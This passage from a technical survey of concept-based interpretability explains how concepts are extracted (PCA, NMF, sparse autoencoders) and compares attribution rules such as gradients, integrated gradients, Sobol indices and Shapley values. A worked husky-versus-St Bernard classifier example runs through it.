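so the coefficients UM with the correspondingly altered concept vectors rebuild every activation equally well. Rescaling is the special case in which M has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. Each extraction method narrows the choice in its own way:

| Method | Rescaling | Change of basis | What remains open |
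|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Ruled out, since the active coefficient is always 1 | Ruled out, since only one concept is active | The order of the concepts |
| PCA | Ruled out, since vectors have length one | Ruled out by perpendicular vectors sorted by variation | The sign of each vector, and the choice among directions with equal variation |
| NMF | Allowed, unless the analyst also fixes the lengths | Restricted by the ban on negative numbers | Often several bases |
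| SAE | Ruled out if the vectors have length one | Restricted by sparsity | Often several bases, depending on size and random seed |

In PCA, many sets of perpendicular vectors of length one give the same error, because one can rotate the whole set without increasing it. Sorting the directions by how much the activations vary along them picks out one set for the given activations, but does not make the directions meaningful.

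Non-negativity can allow more than one basis. The basis vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) contain no negative numbers, nor do (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the husky's coefficients are non-negative in both bases. Considering other activations may rule one out. For example, (0.5, 1) has an exact non-negative decomposition only in the second basis. But that basis consists of the axes of the latent space, so its "concepts" are individual units of the network. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that NMF produces this solution whenever it has as many concepts as the layer has dimensions.

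Fixing the length of the vectors also helps in training SAEs that encourage sparsity by penalising the sum of the coefficients. Without a fixed length, training could make this penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the coefficients, with no gain in sparsity. With the length fixed, the requirement of sparsity favours the basis in which a typical activation needs the fewest concepts.

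However, the sparsest description may not consist of the simplest concepts. If an SAE adds a third vector, (0.96, 0.29), in the same direction as the husky's activation, it can describe the photograph with one coefficient, 2.72, instead of two. If the training data contain many huskies in the snow, training for sparsity favors learning "fur in snow" as a separate concept.

### Different dictionary sizes, different concepts

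Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models. Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a definitive and complete set of indivisible concepts. If so, a larger SAE should find the same concepts as a smaller one, plus those the smaller one missed.

To compare two SAEs, the researchers moved concepts from the larger one into the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If a concept reduces the error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacks. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already represents that information and the added concept duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, they treated a concept as new if its vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller SAE.

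By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 concepts in the second-smallest SAE (43%) had no counterpart among the 768 concepts in the smallest. Many others were finer versions of concepts in the smallest SAE. Some resembled several of its concepts, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them, as in the "fur in snow" example.

To check this, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the concept vectors of the first. They took the 49,152 vectors of a large GPT-2 SAE and rebuilt each from about four of 2,304 more basic vectors. A concept for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right concept from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The basic vectors also resembled the concepts of a smaller SAE trained directly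 on the activations.

The meta-SAE reproduced only 55% of the variation in the concept vectors, so these parts probably don't capture everything in "Einstein". The study also covers only two language models, the other being Google's Gemma 2 2B, and no very large SAEs. It is still good evidence against a single correct dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An analyst who reports that "Einstein" mattered to an output should therefore remember that they might have reported "scientist" and "Germany" instead if they had used a smaller SAE. Two SAEs of the same size can also differ because of the random seed alone.

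### Active concepts and changes of meaning

Even with one fixed SAE, the coefficients can change in ways that do not match the meaning of the input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" to the sentence "This is a shovel" should activate concepts for yellow without deactivating those for shovel. They built 200 sequences, each starting with a noun and adding as many as five adjectives. At each step, they recorded which concepts were active on the noun and counted how many of the original ones were no longer active.

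Typically, between 20% and 60% of the concepts disappeared. The share rose with each added adjective and was often higher in later layers. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, but the pattern was broadly similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters. TopK SAEs cannot pass this test because they have to drop one concept for every new one they activate. The SAEs for the Gemma models don't have this limit.

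The failure does not seem inherent to SAEs. When Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations that were exact sums of known directions, a combination of two directions activated nearly the same concepts as the two did separately. With 50 dimensions and up to 100 directions, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Activations in real language models may therefore not combine as simply as the formula uV^T implies.

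In the middle layers, about 60% of the missing concepts had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers. Of these previously active concepts, about 80% had a value close to zero on the noun before the SAE applied its cut-off, and few had a strongly negative value. They had faded without the adjective actively suppressing them.

Two known effects only partly explain the losses. Concept vectors overlap, so an adjective can disturb the readings of unrelated concepts, but the researchers judge this effect too small to fully explain the losses. A specific concept can also replace a general one, such as "yellow shovel" replacing "shovel", but SAEs designed to reduce this problem had similar losses to other SAEs.

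Some of the losses may be legitimate. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows the word "a", while in "This is a yellow shovel" it follows an adjective, so a concept that depends on the preceding word should become inactive. The missing concepts were also slightly harder for an automatic method to describe than those that remained, which would fit this explanation. The count gives every active concept the same weight, so losing one with a coefficient of 0.1 counts as much as losing one with a coefficient of 10.

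A second experiment used psychologists' ratings of how typical a word is of its category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Bolik and colleagues measured how many active concepts each word shared with the name of its category. For most categories, this overlap had almost no correlation with the human ratings. Sorting words into categories by this overlap worked no better than sorting them by the cosine similarity of the original activations. Although a person can often make sense of a single SAE concept, the list of concepts active on a word is a less reliable guide to what the word means.

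## The signal function: choosing the number to explain

To find out which of an activation's concepts matter to the output, an analyst has to choose one number to explain. The signal function, g, computes this number from a point in latent space, and g can be any function from R^p to a single number.

The analyst evaluates g on the rebuilt activation uV^T instead of the original a. The result, g(uV^T), depends only on the k concept coefficients, so the analyst can vary a coefficient and see how the result changes. Fel and colleagues allow for signals such as the cosine similarity with a sentence, but their experiments use only the outputs of image classifiers.

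The choice of signal determines what is explained. The logit of one class is suited to explaining what supports that class, and the difference between two logits is suited to explaining why the network favors one class over the other. A class's probability compares it with all the other classes at once.

Some authors use "signal" to mean something other than the output of g. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use "signal direction" for the direction in which a network encodes a concept, as opposed to "distractor" directions, which carry noise and unrelated information. Doumanoglou and colleagues do the same, and call the amount of the concept in an activation the "signal value". In this usage, a signal direction is a concept vector, and a signal value is roughly a concept coefficient.

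### The logit of one class

At the penultimate layer, the logit splits into one term per concept. Because g sees only the rebuilt activation, the residual's term drops out:

g(uV^T) = u₁(v₁·w) + … + u_k(v_k·w) + c.

Here w is the vector of the class's weights and c is the constant. A concept's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by v_i·w, which is how much one unit of the concept adds to the logit.

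Suppose the classifier that receives the photograph of the husky in the snow has two classes, St Bernard and husky, and that both constants are zero. The weights are (1, −0.5) for St Bernard and (0.8, 0.5) for husky. With the fur vector (1, 0) and the snow vector (0.6, 0.8), one unit of fur adds 1 to the St Bernard logit, and one unit of snow adds 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. The photograph contains two units of fur and one of snow, which gives these contributions:

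| Signal | Fur | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Bernard logit | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Husky logit | 1.6 | 0.88 | 2.48 |
| St Bernard logit minus husky logit | 0.4 | −0.68 | −0.28 |

Judging by the St Bernard logit alone, both concepts support St Bernard, and fur supports it ten times as much as snow. But this doesn't explain why the classifier chose husky.

A logit of 2.2 is also hard to interpret on its own. Doumanoglou and colleagues subtract from it the logit of the same class for an artificial baseline, a set of activations for which the network's prediction is uncertain. They call the difference the explanation logit. The constant c cancels out in the subtraction. Explaining this difference means identifying what separates the image from one that the network could not classify with any confidence.

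### The difference between two logits

To explain why a network chose one class over another, one can subtract one logit from the other. The difference is still linear at the penultimate layer. Its weight vector is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, here (0.2, −1), so each concept's contribution is the difference between its contributions to the two logits.

In the example, the difference is −0.28, so the classifier predicts husky. Snow raises the St Bernard logit by 0.2 and the husky logit by 0.88, which lowers the difference by 0.68. Without snow, the difference would be 0.4 and the classifier would predict St Bernard. Fur contributes the most to both logits, but it affects the difference between them less than snow does.

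Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, object to single-class explanations in general because a feature that is important for one class may be just as important for others, so it may not help to tell the classes apart.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit can change the logits' gradients without changing the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the example, adding (0, −1) to both weight vectors makes them (1, −1.5) and (0.8, −0.5). The new classifier gives the same probabilities for every image, but the snow now contributes −0.6 to the St Bernard logit instead of +0.2. Its contribution to the difference between the two logits is still −0.68.

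*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that training a network twice could produce two models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients, and concludes that individual logits are meaningless on their own. "Meaningless" seems too strong for a fixed network, which does compute the logit, and the decomposition of that logit is exact. But a single logit is a poor basis for claims about the network's decision, because its gradient can differ between models with the same outputs.

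A difference between logits avoids this problem, but the analyst has to pick the rival class, and the ranking depends on that choice. In the example, snow separates a husky from a St Bernard, but it would be less useful for separating a husky from an Arctic fox.

One can also explain the predicted class directly, without a graded signal. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for two kinds of minimal concept sets, meaning sets with no superfluous concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction. For others, changing the prediction required erasing both "bay"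 and "countryside". A ranking that tests one concept at a time could miss such a pair. However, these sets do not show how close the decision was.

### The probability of a class

With two classes, the probability p of St Bernard depends only on the difference d between the two logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

For d = −0.28, this gives p = 0.43. The slope of the probability with respect to any coefficient is the slope of the difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.245 here. One more unit of fur raises the difference by 0.2, so the slope of the probability for fur is about 0.05. For snow, it is about −0.17.

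The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two classes are equally likely, and shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. When the logits differ by 5, it is about 0.007. A concept that made the classifier certain could therefore have a slope close to zero. The factor is the same for every concept in an image, so it does not change their order within that image, but it affects averages over many images because images with uncertain predictions count for more.

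With more than two classes, the slope of the probability of class t is

p_t(1 − p_t) × (slope of logit t − Σ α_s × slope of logit s),

where the sum runs over all the other classes and α_s is the share of class s in their combined probability. A probability therefore compares the class with a weighted average of its rivals, in which the most plausible rivals count most. The analyst does not have to choose one.

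Wang and Wang proposed this weighted comparison for heatmaps, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated their experiments. The first experiment changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures very slightly along the gradients of different signals, then ran nine classifiers on the results. Following the gradient of the logit raised the logit, while following the gradient of the weighted comparison, or of the difference from the strongest rival, raised the probability and the classifiers' accuracy. Comparing the class with the plain average of all the others had much the same effect as using the logit alone, probably because most of the other classes were not serious rivals.

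A second experiment used a bird species classifier on pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. On average, this runner-up had 29% of the combined probability of the top two species. Eriksson and colleagues kept the regions that a heatmap marked as supporting the runner-up and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share rose to 46% when the heatmap was based on the logit and to 76% when it was based on the probability.

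These experiments concern pixels and heatmaps, but the algebra of the softmax is the same for concepts. The comparison somewhat favors the probability-based heatmap, because the second experiment measures success by relative probability, which is close to what that heatmap explains. The logit-based gradient also did what it was meant to do in the first experiment, which was to raise the logit. The results are better evidence that the signals suit different questions than that one of them is best.

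The logit difference is probably the most useful choice for explaining a decision between two known candidates. At the penultimate layer, the concepts' contributions to it add up exactly, while their effects on a probability generally do not because the softmax is non-linear. The logit difference also does not saturate as the classifier becomes more certain.

### Splitting the class weights instead of the activation

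The methods so far split the activation into concepts. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split the weights instead:

w = s₁q₁ + … + s_n q_n + r_w.

Each q_i is a vector for a named concept, s_i is the amount of it in the class, and r_w is the part of the weights that the concepts leave unexplained. The logit then becomes

a·w + c = s₁(q₁·a) + … + s_n(q_n·a) + r_w·a + c.

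Zhou and colleagues obtained the vectors by training a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts, using pictures in which people had outlined and labelled them. Yeh and colleagues note that TCAV obtains its vectors the same way. For each class, the method starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the concept that shortens r_w the most. It requires the amounts s_i to be positive because negated concepts are harder to understand.

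Decomposing a class's weights selects concepts that depend on the class but not on the image. Every picture that the network classifies as a living room gets the same list of concepts, and only their contributions differ. Decomposing the activation instead gives each image one set of coefficients, which is used for every class. This makes it easier to compare two classes, whose weights may otherwise decompose into different concepts.

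The two approaches can agree exactly. In the husky example, they do if the q's are the decoding directions, which are (1, −0.75) for fur and (0, 1.25) for snow. The husky weights (0.8, 0.5) are 0.8 times the first plus 0.88 times the second, so fur contributes 1.6 and snow 0.88, as before. If we instead use the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) as the q's, the same weights are 0.425 times the first plus 0.625 times the second. The logit is still 2.48, but snow now contributes more than fur, 1.375 compared with 1.105.

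Zhou and colleagues' vectors are classifier weights, so they are closer to decoding directions. A true decoding direction must not respond to the other concepts, but each classifier was trained separately, so its weights may not meet this requirement.

For one picture that a network classified as a living room, the concepts that contributed most were "wall" (24.8%), "sofa" (9.3%) and "table" (6.25%). The method can also reveal suspicious reasoning. For example, when the network VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, "airplane" was one of the main contributors. In a survey, people on average found these explanations more reasonable than heatmaps, but this does not show that the explanations are faithful to the network.

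The residual, the part that the concepts leave unexplained, made up 40.2% of the living-room explanation and averaged 65.9% for a ResNet50 that classifies scenes. Zhou and colleagues say this suggests that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their 660 concepts. They add that even a very long list of concepts might not explain the rest, because a network may use visual features that have no name.

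### Signals at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, where g is non-linear, the exact split no longer applies, and a concept's effect depends on what else is in the image. Suppose the signal is the output of a later unit that adds the fur and snow coefficients, subtracts 2.5 and applies a ReLU:

g(uV^T) = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 2.5).

For the husky, the signal is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5. Removing the fur alone or the snow alone lowers it by 0.5, to zero, so the two effects add up to 1, twice the signal. In a picture with two units of fur and 0.2 of snow, the signal is zero, and a small change in either coefficient has no effect. The effect of a unit of snow varies between images, so different scoring rules can give different answers.

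Zhou and colleagues adapt their method to this case by replacing w with the gradient of the logit, averaged over the positions in the image. The gradient depends on the activation, so each image gets its own weight vector and its own list of concepts. The gradient also describes only how the logit responds to small changes around that activation. In the example, the gradient at the husky's activation is 1 for both concepts, so the estimated drop in the signal from removing the fur would be 2, but the actual drop is 0.5.

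Leaving out the residual does not change the effect of any concept at the penultimate layer, but it can at an earlier layer. If the residual of the husky's activation lowered the input to the ReLU by 1, the unit's true output would be zero, and small changes in fur or snow would not change it. On the rebuilt activation, both concepts would still appear to matter. Comparing g(uV^T) with g(a) would reveal the difference here, but equal values would not prove that g responds to the concepts the same way at both points.

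## Importance scores: measuring each concept's influence

An attribution method turns the concept coefficients u of one input into k importance scores, φ₁ to φ_k, one per concept. ACE and ICE use gradients for this, and CRAFT uses Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more scoring rules from the literature on heatmaps.

In the earlier example of the husky in the snow, the coefficients are 2 for fur and 1 for snow, and the signal is the St Bernard logit, which is 2.2. Each unit of fur adds 1 to this logit, and each unit of snow adds 0.2.

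### The gradient and the TCAV score

The simplest score is the gradient, also known as saliency:

φ_i = ∂g(uV^T) / ∂u_i.

It measures how fast the signal rises as the coefficient grows. Increasing u_i by a small amount ε moves the rebuilt activation by εv_i, so the gradient equals

lim (ε→0) [g(uV^T + εv_i) − g(uV^T)] / ε = ∇g(uV^T) · v_i.

This is the directional derivative of g along the concept vector v_i. One forward and one backward pass through g give the scores of all k concepts, so this is among the rules that need the least compute. For the St Bernard logit, it gives 1 for fur and 0.2 for snow.

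TCAV uses the same derivative but takes it at the original activation h(x) instead of the rebuilt one. Its global score for a class is the share of the class's inputs for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV_i = (number of inputs x in the class with ∇g(h(x)) · v_i > 0) / (number of inputs in the class).

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every input towards the class, and a score near 0 means it pushes almost none. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 0.5 implies no consistent effect.

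Even a set of random pictures yields a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the derivative, not its size. At the penultimate layer, the derivative is v_i·w for every image, so a single concept vector can only score 1 or 0. Fur and snow both score 1 for St Bernard, although a unit of fur adds five times as much to the logit as a unit of snow. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of how concepts affect language models, therefore uses the derivative itself, which also gives a separate score for each input.

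*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with counting signs. If a concept has almost no effect, its derivative is close to zero, and small errors in the concept vector determine the sign. More example pictures make the vector more precise, but they also bring the derivative of a neutral concept closer to zero, so its sign remains random. The usual remedy is to divide the pictures into batches, train a vector on each and average the scores, but smaller batches make each vector noisier.

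Their alternative is to train one vector on all the pictures and replace the count with a smooth function. Each input contributes Φ(α × derivative), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With α = 1, fur scores 0.84 and snow 0.58, so the two concepts no longer tie. A very large α gives the original TCAV score.

Assuming Gaussian noise, Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for α. One matches the mean of the batch method without increasing the variance. The other turns the score into a probability that the concept's influence is positive. This probability helps decide whether an effect exists, but it doesn't measure importance, because even a weak effect can have a probability near 1 if the data are good enough.

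### Accounting for how much of a concept is present

The gradient does not depend on how much of a concept the image contains, at least when g is linear. Snow scores 0.2 even for a photograph with no snow in it. Multiplying the gradient by the coefficient fixes this at no extra cost:

φ_i = u_i × ∂g(uV^T) / ∂u_i.

An absent concept now scores zero. In the husky photograph, fur scores 2 and snow scores 0.2, which match their contributions in the split of the logit. The two rules can rank concepts differently. In a photograph with 0.1 units of fur and 1 unit of snow, fur has the larger gradient, but snow contributes 0.2 to the logit and fur only 0.1.

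If g is non-linear, the gradient at the image's own coefficients may not be typical of the gradients at smaller amounts. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline u′ to u:

φ_i = (u_i − u′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂u_i, evaluated at u′ + α(u − u′), dα.

In practice, one averages the gradient at a number of points on the line. Fel and colleagues use 30, which takes about 30 times as much computation as a single gradient. Apart from approximation error, the scores add up to g at the image minus g at the baseline, a property called completeness. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) uses this method rather than plain gradients to interpret a detector of solar wind structures because it satisfies completeness.

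For a linear signal with a baseline of zero, the gradient is the same everywhere on the line, so the integral equals that gradient and the scores are again 2 and 0.2. However, the appendix of Fel and colleagues gives scores half as large, ½u_i(v_i·w), because it differentiates g(αu) with respect to u. This introduces an extra factor of α, whose integral from 0 to 1 is ½. The method requires the gradient of g evaluated at the point αu, without that factor.

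With the published formula, fur would score 1 and snow 0.1. These add up to 1.1, but the logit rises by 2.2 between the baseline and the image, so the formula violates completeness. The mistake halves every score, so the ranking stays the same. It matters only to someone who reads the scores as contributions to the logit.

### Adding noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the coefficients:

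φ_i = average over δ of ∂g((u + δ)V^T) / ∂u_i,

where δ is random noise from a normal distribution. This reduces the influence of small irregularities in g. VarGrad uses the same altered copies but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average, so it measures how unsteady a concept's effect is near the image. Fel and colleagues use 30 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which again costs about 30 gradients.

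For a linear signal, the noise does not change the gradient, so SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient and VarGrad gives every concept a score of zero. VarGrad therefore cannot rank concepts at the penultimate layer when the signal is a logit.

### Removing and masking concepts

Other rules need no gradients. They change the coefficients, run g again and compare the results, so they work even if g is available only as a black box. Occlusion sets one coefficient to zero at a time:

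φ_i = g(uV^T) − g(uV^T with u_i = 0).

This takes k + 1 runs of g. Without fur, the St Bernard logit falls from 2.2 to 0.2, so fur scores 2. Without snow, it falls to 2, so snow scores 0.2.

RISE weakens many concepts at once. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, which together form a mask m, and averages the signal over the masks that leave concept i intact:

φ_i = E[g((u ⊙ m)V^T) | m_i = 1].

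Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and E is the average over the masks. When fur is intact, snow is on average at half strength, so fur scores 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. Similarly, snow scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. Every score includes half of the other concepts' contributions, so a concept that is absent from the photograph would still score 1.1. RISE scores are therefore suitable for ranking concepts but not for measuring their individual contributions.

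Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the signal involves a concept. The index that CRAFT uses is

φ_i = E[Var(g((u ⊙ m)V^T) | all entries of m except m_i)] / Var(g((u ⊙ m)V^T)).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every entry of the mask except the i-th is fixed. It includes the concept's own effect and all its interactions with other concepts. A standard estimator of these indices needs N(k + 2) runs of g, where N is the number of random samples. With the 32 samples that Fel and colleagues use, ten concepts take 384 runs.

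HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, also starts from random masks, but each mask either keeps a concept or removes it. It then measures the statistical dependence between the presence of concept i and the signal:

φ_i = Tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)².

K is an N × N matrix that uses a function called a kernel to compare every pair of masks by their entry for concept i, and L uses a kernel to compare the corresponding outputs. H subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The method needs one run of g per mask and can detect non-linear dependence with a suitable kernel. With the simplest kernel, which multiplies the two values, HSIC is the squared covariance between the concept's presence and the signal.

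### Shapley values

Occlusion removes each concept only from the complete image. Shapley values, which come from game theory, consider every combination of the other concepts:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of concepts that do not include i, |S| is the number of concepts in S, and F(S) is a value for S. The score is the average change in F from adding concept i, over all possible orders of adding the concepts. If F(S) is the St Bernard logit with the coefficients of all concepts outside S set to zero, the order makes no difference, and the scores are again 2 and 0.2.

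Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this formula to a measure of the model's accuracy instead of a logit. For a given set of concepts, they train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, which the model's later layers then classify. Their completeness score is the accuracy of this procedure minus the accuracy of guessing, divided by the original model's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. It is 1 if the concepts preserve the model's accuracy and 0 if they are no better than guessing. A concept's ConceptSHAP value is the share of this score that the Shapley formula assigns to it.

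They chose the Shapley formula because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the completeness score of the full set. Two concepts that make the same difference to every set get equal scores, and a concept that never makes a difference gets zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two measures are the weighted sums of the separate scores. This last condition lets them calculate a score for each class and combine these into an overall score.

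ConceptSHAP can identify important concepts that a gradient-based score misses. Suppose the correct output is 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept is present in half of the inputs. Knowing all the concepts except one is no better than guessing, so a concept helps only when it completes the set. ConceptSHAP gives each of the m concepts a score of 1/m. But adding any one concept raises the output for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half, so a TCAV score would tend towards 0.5 and suggest no effect.

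A concept's contribution to accuracy can differ from its effect on the output. In a film review classifier, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a joint completeness score of 0.97. One concept, with words such as "worst" and "awful", had a ConceptSHAP score of 0.280, and another, with milder negative words, had a score of 0.306. Appending typical phrases for the first concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases for the second lowered it only to 0.364. The researchers suggest that the milder concept may help to detect weakly negative reviews that the other concept misses. The two concepts for positive sentiment also scored above zero, because ConceptSHAP measures how useful a concept is for the classification, not whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

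The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, but the 53 concepts in one of the experiments on animal pictures have about 9 × 10¹⁵. *Beyond Rewards* (2022), which studies the behaviour of groups of artificial agents, uses an approximation called KernelSHAP to estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. ConceptSHAP also has to train the network that rebuilds the activations, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) objects that this can take a long time.

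### All the rules on one logit

For a linear signal, every rule except HSIC has a simple formula that does not depend on technical choices. Writing s_i for v_i·w, the effect of one unit of concept i on the logit, the results for the husky photograph are:

| Rule | Score for a linear signal | Fur | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | s_i | 1 | 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | s_i | 1 | 0.2 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
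| Gradient × coefficient | u_i s_i | 2 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | u_i s_i | 2 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion | u_i s_i | 2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values of the logit | u_i s_i | 2 | 0.2 |
| RISE | c + ½(Σ_j u_j s_j + u_i s_i) | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Sobol index | (u_i s_i)² / Σ_j (u_j s_j)² | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The formulas assume a baseline of zero, and the example also sets the constant c to zero. RISE halves each concept's contribution and adds the same amount to each, so it always ranks the concepts in the same order as their contributions. Fel and colleagues prove that RISE, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × coefficient are optimal at this layer by three common tests of faithfulness.

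The Sobol index squares each contribution, which turns a tenfold gap between fur and snow into a hundredfold one. Squaring also removes the sign. For the difference between the St Bernard and husky logits, fur contributes 0.4 and snow −0.68. The Sobol indices are 0.26 for fur and 0.74 for snow, so snow ranks first even though it counts against St Bernard. With the simplest kernel, HSIC is also proportional to the squared contribution, so it has the same problem. An analyst using either method should check the sign of the contribution before concluding that a high-ranking concept supports the class.

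### When concepts interact

The agreement between the rules breaks down when g is non-linear. For the later unit max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 2.5), which needs both fur and snow to reach its output of 0.5 for the husky photograph, the rules give:

| Rule | Fur | Snow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
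| Shapley values of the signal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Sobol index | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1.62 |

Only integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the signal, and they divide it differently. Shapley values give the two concepts equal credit because the unit needs both to become active. Integrated gradients increases both coefficients together from zero. The unit becomes active five sixths of the way along this path, and from there fur's coefficient grows twice as fast as snow's, so fur gets twice the credit. Neither division is wrong, because g does not determine how to split a joint effect.

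Occlusion counts the joint effect twice, and gradient × coefficient overestimates the total by a factor of six because it assumes the slope at the photograph holds all the way down to zero.

Sobol indices add up to 1 for a linear signal, but here they add up to 1.62, because the indices for fur and snow both include the roughly 62% of the variance that comes from the combination of the two. A sum well above 1 is therefore a useful sign that a ranking of single concepts omits interactions between them.

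### Choosing a baseline

The baseline defines what it means for a concept to be absent. Zero is a natural choice for NMF, where a coefficient of zero means the concept is absent. With PCA, if the analyst has subtracted the average activation, a coefficient of zero means an average amount of the concept. With an SAE that adds a constant vector, setting all the coefficients to zero gives that vector, not a zero activation.

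The baseline can also be a typical image. If the average picture in a collection contains 2 units of fur and 0.2 of snow, occlusion and integrated gradients give the husky photograph a score of 0 for fur and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for snow. Snow now ranks first because the photograph has only an average amount of fur. The gradient doesn't use a baseline, so it stays the same. A zero baseline is suited to explaining what makes up the logit, while a typical image is suited to explaining why this logit differs from the usual one.

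Removing a concept can also create an activation unlike any the network normally produces. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that if the recorded activations occupy only part of the latent space, and an intervention moves them partly out of that region, the records are compatible with any attribution score for that intervention. An analyst who has the whole network can still get a number by running g on the altered activation, but that number may reflect how g behaves on activations that never occur rather than how it uses the concept in real images.

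### The ranking belongs to the basis

Even when the network, photograph, signal and rule stay the same, the scores depend on the concept basis. In the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), the husky's activation has the coefficients 2.6 and 0.8. The St Bernard weights are 1 and −0.5, so the contributions are 2.6 and −0.4. They still add up to 2.2, but the score for fur has risen from 2 to 2.6, although its vector is unchanged. The second concept now counts against St Bernard, whereas snow counted slightly in its favour.

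The gradient also depends on the length of the concept vectors. If the fur vector doubles in length, its gradient doubles to 2 while its coefficient halves to 1. Their product is still 2, so gradient × coefficient, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the Sobol index are unaffected. Anyone ranking concepts by plain gradients or SmoothGrad should first give all the vectors the same length. The length also affects SmoothGrad and VarGrad by determining how far noise of a given size moves the activation.

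Duplicate vectors cause a different problem. Suppose the basis contains the fur vector twice, and the extraction method splits the two units of fur equally between the copies. Each copy then contributes 1 instead of 2, so a concept with a contribution of 1.5 would rise from second place to first. Each copy has a Sobol index of 0.49 but keeps a gradient of 1, so a gradient ranking would list the same concept twice at the full score.

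ConceptSHAP also divides the credit between two identical concepts, because adding either one to a set of other concepts has the same effect. To avoid this, Yeh and colleagues removed one vector from any pair with an inner product above 0.95, which reduced the 70 concepts in the animal picture experiment to 53. This removes near-copies, but a concept can still be spread across several quite different vectors.

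### From one input to many

All of these rules except TCAV and ConceptSHAP score a concept's importance for one input at a time. The simplest global score is the average of these scores over a set of inputs. At the penultimate layer, a concept's average contribution is its average coefficient times s_i, so a common concept can outrank a rare one that has a larger effect when it appears.

Averages can also hide a concept's influence when it raises the signal in some images and lowers it in others. If a concept adds 1 to the signal in half of the images and subtracts 1 in the others, its average contribution is zero. The average of the absolute values is 1, and so is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared score. These two measures show the size of the concept's influence but not its direction, so it helps to report the plain average as well. Fel and colleagues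 also count how often each concept is the most important one in an image.

### Recent uses

Many recent studies apply integrated gradients to concept coefficients. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, use it to compare pairs of image classifiers. They extract ten concepts per class, with NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers, and score them at the penultimate layer. They then replace one concept's coefficients with values predicted from the other model's activations. Inaccurate predictions changed the logits only when the concept had a high score. This supports the scores, although at this layer one would expect a concept with a small contribution to have little effect on the logits.

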